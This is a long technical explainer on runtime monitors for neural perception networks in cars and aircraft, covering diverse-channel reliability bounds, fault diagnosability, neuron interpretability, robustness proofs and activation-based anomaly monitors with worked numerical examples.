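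Their argument replaces one of the two failure rates with a different quantity. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its design, which does not change from one demand to the next. So learning that A has just failed, perhaps because the demand was a hard one, says nothing about it, and the two numbers can be multiplied:

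P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The bound holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does. Assessors also have doubts that affect both channels, such as whether the safety requirements are right. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for these doubts and suggest a value of 1 in 100,000. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C.

I don't see how a monitor that watches a perception network can claim this bound if it also relies on a network to recognise pedestrians. The claim is that the channel will never fail, and Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in testing disproves it. Pedestrian detectors routinely fail in testing. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate is tiny rather than zero, but a network that misses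 one pedestrian in 1,000 fails far too often to meet that standard either.

A geometric monitor such as Perception Simplex has a better claim. Its algorithm is short, and its designers proved which obstacles it will find. But Littlewood and Rushby judge a channel as a whole, including its sensors, and the proof assumes that the laser beams return. So the bound applies only while the assumptions hold, and another term has to cover the times when they fail unnoticed:

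P(both miss) ≤ P(network misses and the assumptions fail unnoticed) + p_A × p_B

Suppose the assumptions fail unnoticed in 1 scene in 1,000, and the network misses 1 obstacle in 10 in such scenes. The first term is then 1 in 10,000, ten times the second term with the values used above. In this case, detecting fog reliably would help much more than further proof.

An aircraft incident that Littlewood and Rushby discuss shows another way a correct monitor can cause harm. In 1997 an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor classed roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and attributed them to a failed data connection, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were struggling to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but an implausible reading is only a rough indication of a broken connection. How well a monitored property matches the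 event behind it varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby measure it as "reliability, not perfection". A rule that treats every upright lidar cluster of a certain size as a person also relies on a rough indication.

The second incident concerned an Airbus A340 whose engines ran short of fuel over Europe in 2005, although there was plenty in other tanks. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to prevent false alarms. Perception Simplex makes a related compromise by leaving obstacles that both it and the main software have found to the main software, so the absence of an alarm depends partly on the software it monitors.

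### Finding out which channel is wrong

A disagreement between two channels shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. That may be enough for a car that can simply stop, but a car that has to keep driving needs to know which channel to trust. There is a theory of how much redundancy this requires.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted it from work on computers with many processors. Each module tests some of the others by comparing outputs. A working module judges correctly, while the verdict of a faulty one may be right or wrong. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always reveal exactly which modules are faulty, as long as there are no more than t of them. For a system of n modules, this requires that:

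- n is at least 2t + 1, so the working modules are in the majority
- at least t other modules test each module
- the tests are spread widely enough that no group of modules is cut off from the rest (the theorem gives an exact count)

Two modules can therefore never identify a fault, and three can identify one if they all test each other. Five modules meet the first condition for identifying two faults, but they can identify only one if each tests only the next in a ring. If module 1 is faulty, its test of module 2 is unreliable, and no other module tests module 2.

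In a perception system, two faulty modules can also agree. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, allow for this with a weaker kind of test. It passes if both outputs are right and fails if exactly one is wrong, but may pass or fail if both are wrong. They point out that comparing two classifiers trained on similar data cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong label. With tests of this kind between pairs of outputs, similar conditions still guarantee that the faults can be identified, again up to a maximum number of simultaneous faults.

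Common causes can produce more faults than the theory's assumed maximum. Three channels that all test one another, such as a camera, a lidar and a radar, are enough to identify one fault. But if fog makes the camera and the lidar both miss a stopped car that the radar detects, the test results are the same as if the radar had reported a car that wasn't there. Assuming at most one fault then leads to the wrong conclusion that the radar is faulty. The mathematics is sound, but justifying the assumed maximum takes the same evidence on joint errors as before.

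Antonante and colleagues tried their methods on Baidu's Apollo software in a driving simulator, with scenarios such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Eighteen tests compared the obstacle lists from the camera, lidar, radar and sensor fusion in pairs, checking for differing numbers of obstacles, positions more than 2.5 metres apart and conflicting classes. The best method combined the test results using probabilities learned from examples, and identified faults in the outputs with about 97 per cent accuracy.

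It was worse at identifying the module responsible, at 83 per cent. A crude rule that always attributed the fault to the sensor the designers trusted least reached 86 per cent, but Antonante and colleagues explain that this rule tends to report too many faults. The eighteen tests only compare the modules with one another, so none would detect an obstacle missing from all four lists. Antonante and colleagues also note that a system may have enough redundancy for obstacles but too little for traffic lights.

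### When the second channel is also a network

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture from Clausthal University of Technology in which the other channels are also networks. A "function monitor" compares the outputs of several perception networks. It uses the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance to calculate a zone around the car, and ignores everything outside. Within the zone, a majority of the networks must confirm each object. If their reports differ in class, distance or size by more than the hazard analysis allows, the monitor raises an alarm and the system excludes the inconsistent network.

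The researchers tested this in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3 that ran one network for its camera and another for its lidar. They stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the road. The camera network detected a truck, but the lidar network did not detect a vehicle. When the poster entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

With only two networks there is no majority, so the test showed that the monitor can detect a disagreement, but not that it can decide which network to exclude. The poster is also a favourable case, because it fools cameras in a way that lidars resist well. Aslam and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative and give no rates for missed errors or false alarms. They plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads.

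An object that both networks miss is more worrying. Another of their tests used a person lying in the road, a posture absent from the training data. If neither network had reported him, their lists would have matched and the function monitor would not have raised an alarm. To cover this possibility, the architecture includes a second monitor that checks for unfamiliar scenes and a backup channel that clusters lidar points by fixed geometric rules. The researchers have not yet tested the automatic switch to that backup.

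A vision-language model, which takes an image and answers questions about it in words, is another candidate for a second observer. An engineer can put the safety rule to it almost as written, by asking whether there is a person in the car's path. Its training data is usually much broader than a driving network's, so it may well recognise an odd posture or an unusual vehicle, which is a reason to hope for a low covariance. But it would receive the same camera image, with the same glare and the same hidden child, and it is too complex to be assumed perfect.

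Running the same model several times does not replace a second channel. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on a task that required following paths through an image and naming eight colours in order. The error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model, although a great many wrong sequences were possible. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, even an error consistency of 0.64 would mean that a second run misses about 64 per cent of the pedestrians the first run misses.

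## Why can a safety rule not simply be written over pixels, neurons or layers?

Without an independent second channel, a monitor has to judge the network by the network's own numbers. Nobody knows how to derive a rule about those numbers from a hazard, and some of the reasons usually given for this are much stronger than others.

### Pixels and the missing definition

A high-definition colour image consists of about 6.2 million numbers (1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three intensities each). A safety rule over pixels would be a formula that takes these numbers and returns "true" exactly when a pedestrian is in the car's path. That formula would be a pedestrian detector, so anyone who could write it could use it instead of the network. More generally, Dario and colleagues argue that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions the system will meet,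 and a network can learn from examples instead.

Simple conditions on pixels work for simple faults. For example, a monitor can reject an image that is almost black or has a block of dead pixels. According to Ferreira and colleagues, traditional image processing of this kind is good at detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting, but not good enough at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object.

Some objects are also easier to describe than a pedestrian. For runway images, Dario and colleagues cite work that turns the aircraft's position into geometric conditions on the image, using projection matrices, which map points in space to points in a picture. This is possible because a runway is flat, fixed in place and of known size. The conditions show whether an image belongs to the intended operating conditions, but not whether the network has found the runway. They also require the aircraft's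 position from a source other than the network.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes to fill the gap with another network. Suppose f turns camera images into driving commands and should slow the car for a stop sign. A separately trained "specification network" g takes the place of the missing definition, and a verification program tries to prove:

for every image x: if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate"

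The paper suggests that companies could share specification networks in public repositories, and regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them as references. A proof of this kind covers far more images than any road test. But it depends on the accuracy of g, so it doesn't rule out common-cause failures. If mud makes both networks miss a sign, the "if" part is false, so the statement is true for that image even though the car does not brake.

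*AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications automatically, because relying on people to write them limits formal verification. In experiments across four domains, its specifications did better than ones defined by experts. But a pedestrian specification generated from examples would have the same gaps as the examples, and a monitor is meant to cover those gaps.

### Three features in two neurons

Moving the rule from the pixels to the neurons looks promising, because the network has already done the work of extracting features such as wheels or faces. The trouble is that a neuron need not correspond to one feature. Take a small layer with two neurons that has to represent three things in a patch of the image:

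| In the patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 |
| Road sign | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three with ordinary neurons, where n₁ and n₂ are the two activations:

person = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

horse = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

sign = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

For a person alone, these correctly give 1, 0 and 0, and they are also correct for a horse or a sign alone. A monitor that braked whenever neuron 1 was active would brake for every road sign, because signs also activate it. No single neuron represents "sign", since that feature is spread over both neurons.

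When a person leads a horse across the road, both neurons are active, and the next layer detects a road sign but no person. If the training images contain hardly any people leading horses, this error adds almost nothing to the training loss, so training does not move the network towards a better arrangement.

Researchers call this way of storing features superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, describes it as storing extra features in almost perpendicular directions. Two neurons are too few for three such directions, so the features in the example interfere strongly with each other. With hundreds of neurons, there can be many more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons, and any two features interfere less.

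Training also does not determine which neuron does which job. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same answers. The 128 neurons in the last hidden layer of the traffic-sign LeNet can be arranged in about 10²¹⁵ ways without changing any output, and training from a new random start could lead to any of them. Ferreira and colleagues also note that two networks trained on the same data do not necessarily learn the same features. After retraining, a rule about neuron 57 would then refer to a different feature, or to no particular feature.

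Further training is probably less disruptive. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that a finetuned language model reuses the functions its neurons already had. After each update, someone would still have to check every neuron used in a safety rule.

### How readable are the neurons of real vision networks?

For years, the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things was one in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made such examples famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

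Cammarata also revisits the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The original explanation was that the network stored the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata finds that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His most useful result for a monitor's designer comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, neurons covered broader concepts,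 such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in the large ones they split into specific types. Under superposition, a shortage of neurons would be expected to force unrelated concepts together instead.

If this holds up, it weakens the usual objection to rules over neurons, at least for networks that engineers design to be readable. But Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company whose business is interpretability, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis. What counts as "easily interpretable" is also partly a matter of judgement. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so engineers who receive a finished network can't assume that its neurons are readable. A news summary by Newsroom America (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting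 but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

Most of the follow-up work concerns language models, and its results are mixed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study that Cammarata co-wrote, finds that most neurons in the model it examined have one dominant role, but some have several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. It also finds that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

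Even if individual neurons were readable, a safety rule based on them could miss the same hazards as the network. Suppose a perception network has a neuron that responds only to people. When the network fails to detect a pedestrian, that neuron is probably inactive, because the output depends on it. The rule "brake if the person neuron is active" would then not trigger braking. A readable rule can catch such an error only if it compares parts of the network that might be inconsistent, such as an active neuron for shoes and an output that classifies the road as empty. Methods that extract concepts from activations are one way to build such comparisons.

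A readable feature may also be the wrong one for the hazard. "V shape" clearly describes what a neuron detects, but hazard analyses do not list V shapes as hazards. A safety engineer would still have to establish how often people, in all their postures and clothing, activate the neurons used in a rule.

### The same activations at two speeds

Suppose a camera network misses a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead and reports a clear road. Its activations for that image form a vector, say z = (0, 2.7, 0.4, …). As in the earlier braking example, the car needs half a second to react and can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared.

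| Speed | Stopping distance | Situation when the network produces z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4.6 m | The car can drive on for 15 metres before it has to brake |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 26.25 m | Even if braking starts now, the car hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h |

At the lower speed, the network has about three seconds, or some thirty images at ten per second, to detect the pedestrian before braking becomes urgent. If it does so within the next few images, nobody will notice the error, but at the higher speed the same error can be fatal. The threshold between the two cases is about 12.8 metres per second, or 46 kilometres per hour.

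The vector z is identical in both rows. Any rule that depends on z alone gives the same result for both, so it must either stop the slow car needlessly or let the fast one drive on. A single still image shows very little about how fast the camera is moving, and nothing about whether the car is about to turn off before it reaches the pedestrian. A network that processes video might represent the camera's speed, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

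Ferreira and colleagues cite supporting experiments by Dreossi and colleagues, who looked for the states in which a network's failure leads to a violation of a formal specification. For an autonomous vehicle, obstacle detection errors were a threat only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles.

This obstacle is easier to overcome than the others. The monitor can read the speed from the wheels and the intended path from the planner, then combine them with information from the activations. Ferreira and colleagues consider such context a promising way to refine a monitor's requirements, though they found that nobody had yet explored it for monitoring machine learning. Using it would also require working out from the hazards how large an error the system can tolerate in each state.

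### What a robustness proof establishes

Mathematicians and computer scientists can prove some things about networks. The most familiar is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image x₀ leave the answer unchanged:

for every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε at each pixel: f(x) = f(x₀)

One way to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the network's answer is to send ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) has an activation between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a range for every output score. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the network's answer is higher than the highest possible score for any other.

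The formula does not refer to what is in the road. If x₀ shows a pedestrian and the network outputs "clear road", a proof of robustness shows that the network will also miss the pedestrian in every similar image. A network that outputs "clear road" for every image is useless, yet it is robust for any x₀ and any ε.

Robustness to small pixel changes can conflict with safety. Researchers often allow each pixel to change by up to ε = 8 of 255 intensity levels. At night, a person in dark clothes may differ from the road behind them by less than that. The image with the person is then within the permitted changes to the image without them, so a robust network has to give the same answer for both. Whoever chooses ε therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how faint a pedestrian the network may ignore.

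A proof about x₀ also covers only images close to x₀, but the monitor has to deal with images that nobody has seen before. Strict robustness cannot be extended to all possible images. A long series of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, so a network that never changed its answer after a tiny change would give the same answer for every image. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) covers specifications meant to hold for all inputs. The work it builds on includes proofs that a network is monotonic, meaning that its output moves in only one direction as an input rises, or that its decisions are fair. Like robustness, these properties do not specify whether a pedestrian is in the picture.

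Proofs about a network come much closer to safety rules when its inputs already have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on avoiding collisions, uses inputs such as the distance to another aircraft and its direction and speed. An engineer can write down which combinations lead to a collision. *AutoSpec* cites a study that used this kind of analysis to show that a neural-network version of an early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe. The neurons in those networks are opaque too, but the engineers could state the rule over the inputs and outputs, which they can't do for a camera network.

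### Does a criterion have to be readable?

Many machine-learning researchers would reply that requiring readable rules is too strict. If a combination of activations reliably predicts errors, they would argue, the monitor should use it even if no one can interpret it.

There is some evidence that requiring readability reduces performance. In part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap selected individual neurons in language models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Detecting harmful text is very different from detecting a missed pedestrian, but a trained classifier can combine all the activations in whatever way best fits the labels, and that advantage should carry over to vision.

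The counterargument from safety engineering is that a certifier, the person or body that approves the system, must be able to trace each safety measure back to a hazard. For the runway robot, anyone can follow the chain from the hazard analysis to the monitor's rules and check whether any hazard lacks a rule. Ferreira and colleagues list poor traceability among the basic problems of using machine learning in critical systems. If a criterion is unreadable, the certifier has only a measured error rate, which depends on the test data.

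Suppose a monitor is tested on 100 errors, of which 90 occur by day and 10 at night. It misses 1 of the daytime errors and 4 of those at night, so its missed-error rate is 5 per cent overall but 40 per cent at night. If half of the network's errors in service occur at night, the overall rate rises to about 21 per cent. A certifier who sees only the 5 per cent figure can't tell that the monitor offers much less protection against hitting someone at night.

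In this example, the certifier can find the weakness without knowing what any neuron means, by testing the monitor separately for each hazard. Anyone can read and trace a requirement such as "misses at most 2 per cent of overlooked pedestrians at night, within stopping distance", even if the score behind it is unreadable. So traceability doesn't by itself require readable neurons, as long as there is enough test data for every hazard.

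Readability matters most in cases the tests did not cover. An engineer can see from the factory robot's braking rule that it will also work for a fallen ladder, even if no test ever included one. An unreadable score gives the engineer no comparable reason to expect it to work on a new case. New cases come up all the time in perception, so the certifier's worry is serious, though it does not settle the dispute.

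### How complete an account of a network can researchers give?

A complete account of how a network reaches its answers would satisfy both sides, because engineers could then see why a score predicts errors and when it would stop predicting them. The teams that have worked longest on such accounts have become less ambitious, mostly because of work with language models.

Until December 2026, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems (Nanda, Engels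 and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Estimates of how much researchers understand differ widely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in the news summary of the debate over Cammarata's essay, estimates that they understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. Counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one large language model have one main function. These estimates do not directly contradict each other, because listing what each neuron does falls far short of explaining how billions of weights produce an answer.

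Tigges and colleagues tested how precise such descriptions are. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and simulated its strong activations from the description, they recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable performance. That is impressive for a sentence or two, but a safety rule based on the description would leave out the remaining 27 per cent, along with the weaker activations.

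Perception networks may turn out to be easier to understand than the leading language models. They are usually much smaller, and Cammarata calls his modified InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Nobody has yet used that understanding to derive a safety rule for a car or an aircraft.

Anthropic already monitors its language models through their activations without fully understanding them. In one approach, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) train one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of production monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

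## What does an activation monitor check instead?

An activation monitor checks whether a new image's activations resemble those recorded in training. Neurons "do not have clear semantics as variables", according to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), but nobody has to know what a neuron means to build such a monitor. The methods differ mainly in how they summarise the recorded activations.

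### Recording which neurons fire

The simplest summary keeps one bit per neuron. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, apply it to a layer of ReLU neurons close to the output:

1. Run the trained network on the training images again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, write 1 for every neuron with an activation above zero and 0 for the rest. In a layer of four neurons, the activations (0, 2.7, 0.4, 0) become 0110.
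3. Store the patterns separately for each class.
4. In operation, compute the new image's pattern and compare it with the stored patterns for the class that the network predicts. Raise an alarm if every stored pattern differs from it in more than γ bits.

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of bits in which they differ. With γ = 1, the stored pattern 0110 also covers 1110, 0010, 0100 and 0111.

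A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so a plain list that included all these neighbours could become very long. Cheng and colleagues instead use a binary decision diagram, a graph that a program follows by checking one neuron's bit at a time. Similar patterns share parts of the graph, and a lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. To add the neighbours, the program makes each bit in turn irrelevant, so that 0110 becomes –110, 0–10, 01–0 and 011–, where the dash stands for either value. Such diagrams can handle about 200 neurons in practice. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class score, measured by the derivative of the score with respect to each activation.

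They tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that misread 1.19 per cent of the validation images. The last column below follows from their other figures:

| γ | Images that raise an alarm | Share of alarms where the network is wrong | Share of the network's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

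Cheng and colleagues emphasise that with γ = 2 the monitor rarely raises an alarm, and nearly a third of its alarms are justified. But it misses about five in six of the network's errors. A larger γ makes each alarm more likely to be justified because the monitor flags only the most unusual patterns, which most errors do not produce.

### Recording how strongly they fire

On-off patterns discard the size of each activation. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the range instead. They also start from the correctly classified training images of each class, then divide their activation vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around k centres. They increase k until another cluster improves the fit by less than a threshold τ. For each cluster C, the monitor stores the smallest and largest activation of every neuron, which together define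 a box:

box(C) = [min a₁, max a₁] × [min a₂, max a₂] × … × [min aₙ, max aₙ]

In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the new vector is outside every box of the predicted class. A vector is outside a box if even one neuron is out of range. The check takes well under a millisecond, and each box needs only two numbers per neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network classifies the road ahead as "clear" or "pedestrian". Six training images of clear roads give these activations:

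- by day: (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 2.6) and (1.6, 2.4)
- at night: (3.0, 0.4), (3.4, 0.2) and (3.8, 0.6)

A single box around all six allows neuron 1 to range from 1.0 to 3.8 and neuron 2 from 0.2 to 2.6. With two clusters, the day box is [1.0, 1.6] × [2.0, 2.6] and the night box is [3.0, 3.8] × [0.2, 0.6]. Now the network answers "clear" for four new images:

| New image | Activations | One box | Two boxes |
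|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road by day | (1.4, 2.2) | No alarm, rightly | No alarm, rightly |
| Empty road at dusk | (1.7, 2.3) | No alarm, rightly | False alarm |
| Overturned lorry | (2.4, 1.4) | Missed error | Alarm, rightly |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes at night | (3.3, 0.4) | Missed error | Missed error |

An on-off monitor would accept all four, because both neurons fire in every case.

Clustering catches the lorry but raises a false alarm at dusk, which a graded score can avoid. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) scores a vector against the nearest box, either by counting the bounds it breaks or by adding up the distances by which it breaks them. Using distances, the dusk image scores 0.1 and the lorry 1.4, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

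The pedestrian scores 0, so no threshold helps. If the earlier layers fail to extract the pedestrian from the image, this layer receives much the same numbers as it would for an empty road. The output layer classifies those numbers as "clear", and the monitor compares them with the numbers from clear roads. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a vector inside a box may not belong to that box's class, and suggest running another detection method in parallel.

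In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) also draw boxes around the network's known mistakes. If a vector falls in both a box of correct answers and a box of mistakes, the verdict is "uncertain". Suppose the network had overlooked two pedestrians in training, at (3.2, 0.3) and (3.6, 0.5). The box around them contains (3.3, 0.4), so the monitor would now flag the pedestrian, along with any empty road that gives similar activations. The method needs enough recorded mistakes to draw the boxes. Cheng and colleagues' traffic-sign network got 99.98 per cent of its training images right, which leaves about eight mistakes across 43 classes.

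### Gaussian and Mahalanobis scores

A box's bounds depend on the most extreme training images, so one odd image can stretch it. A Gaussian monitor uses each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ in training instead, and measures how far a new activation a is from the mean:

z = (a − μ) / σ

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95 per cent of them have a z between −2 and 2. In the 128-neuron layer of the traffic-sign LeNet, about six neurons would then be out of range for an ordinary image. The monitor therefore counts the out-of-range neurons and raises an alarm only when the count exceeds a chosen number.

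Counting neurons one by one ignores how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced for this purpose in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, takes this into account:

D² = (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Here a is the new activation vector and μ_c is the mean vector for class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together, and all classes share it. The monitor calculates D² for every class and uses the smallest. For two neurons with correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

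D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the two neurons usually rise and fall together, with ρ = 0.8. An image with z-values of 1.2 and 1.2 gives D² = 1.6, and one with 1.2 and −1.2 gives 14.4. In a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, 95 per cent of vectors have a D² below 6. The second image therefore raises an alarm, although each neuron on its own is well within its usual range.

*Igeood* (2022) points out that Σ often has no inverse, in which case a standard substitute, the pseudo-inverse, is used. Lee and colleagues also combine the scores from several layers, using weights that they fit on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. The designer therefore needs examples of unfamiliar images in advance, and the weights may not suit unfamiliar images of a different kind.

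Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) call the assumption of a Gaussian distribution arbitrary in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. A Gaussian has 99.7 per cent of its values within three standard deviations of the mean, but Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 89 per cent. False-alarm rates calculated by assuming a Gaussian can therefore be far too low, so designers usually set the threshold using real images.

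In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combine Gaussians with boxes. They cluster the vectors of each class, as Henzinger and colleagues do, but give each neuron an interval that should contain about 95 per cent of the cluster's values instead of all of them. For each new vector, the monitor finds the clusters with the nearest centres, counts the neurons whose values fall within their intervals, and raises an alarm if there are too few.

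This monitor's threshold was set so that it raised an alarm on 10 per cent of correctly classified familiar images. It caught 50 per cent of the network's errors on ordinary traffic-sign images and 22 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 figure was twice that of the group's earlier Gaussian monitor, but random alarms at the same rate would have caught 10 per cent.

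### What the guarantees guarantee

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, favour boxes and on-off patterns because they allow exact statements. A box monitor never rejects a vector that was used to build its boxes. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them, the monitor raises an alarm only when the image does not belong to the predicted class. In practice nobody can confirm convergence, because it concerns every image of those classes that might ever occur. Henzinger and colleagues simulated it by adding the test images to the boxes, which necessarily removes all false alarms on those images.

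False alarms became a serious problem when Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, moved from standard image sets to a laboratory race track. A network there turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle, and tiny changes in lighting during the day could trigger a false alarm.

Cheng's solution is to enlarge the monitor by calculation. For each training image, a program considers every possible change of up to Δ per pixel and sends the resulting ranges through the network, as in a robustness proof. This gives a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ for each monitored neuron j. The box then extends from the smallest lower bound to the largest upper bound over all the training images:

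Lⱼ = min lⱼ and Uⱼ = max uⱼ

In an on-off monitor, a neuron whose range spans the threshold may take either bit. The designer can also apply Δ to an early layer's activations instead of the pixels.

If a new image differs from some training image by at most Δ at every pixel, all its monitored activations are guaranteed to be within the stored bounds, so the monitor does not raise an alarm. On the race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. At ten images a second, there would be one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

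This is an improvement, but "provably robust" could easily mislead a safety engineer. The theorem guarantees that the monitor will raise no warning for inputs close enough to the training data, not that the network's answer is correct or that nobody is in danger. As with robustness proofs, a pedestrian at night may be too faint to change any pixel of an empty-road training image by more than Δ, in which case the monitor is guaranteed to raise no warning. Increasing Δ strengthens the guarantee but also enlarges the box, so the monitor may miss more errors.

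These proofs all limit false alarms but not missed errors. Cheng and colleagues (2018) argue that an exact guarantee makes certification easier, because real roads will differ from any test set, which undermines statistical claims. They have a point about alarms, since an alarm always means an unrecorded pattern. But when the monitor raises no alarm, the car drives on, and the certifier knows only that the activations were similar to recorded ones.

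Boxes can also support a proof about the network's output, as the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes. An engineer lists the unsafe outputs, and a verification program tries to prove that no vector inside the box leads to one of them. The program can skip the image and the early layers, which makes the proof much easier. In operation, the monitor checks that the vector is inside the box. Such a proof could rule out an extreme steering command, for example, but not the error with the pedestrian at night, because "clear" is an acceptable output when the road is clear.

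### When the network misses an object

The monitors described so far start from the class that the network predicts. An object detector outputs a list of objects, and a pedestrian it misses is not on that list. The monitor then has no predicted class to look up and no confidence score to check for that pedestrian.

Researchers therefore often monitor the whole scene. They run the detector on labelled recordings, mark each frame where it makes an error, and train a second network to recognise those frames from the detector's activations. The second network thus learns from actual errors instead of measuring similarity to the training data.

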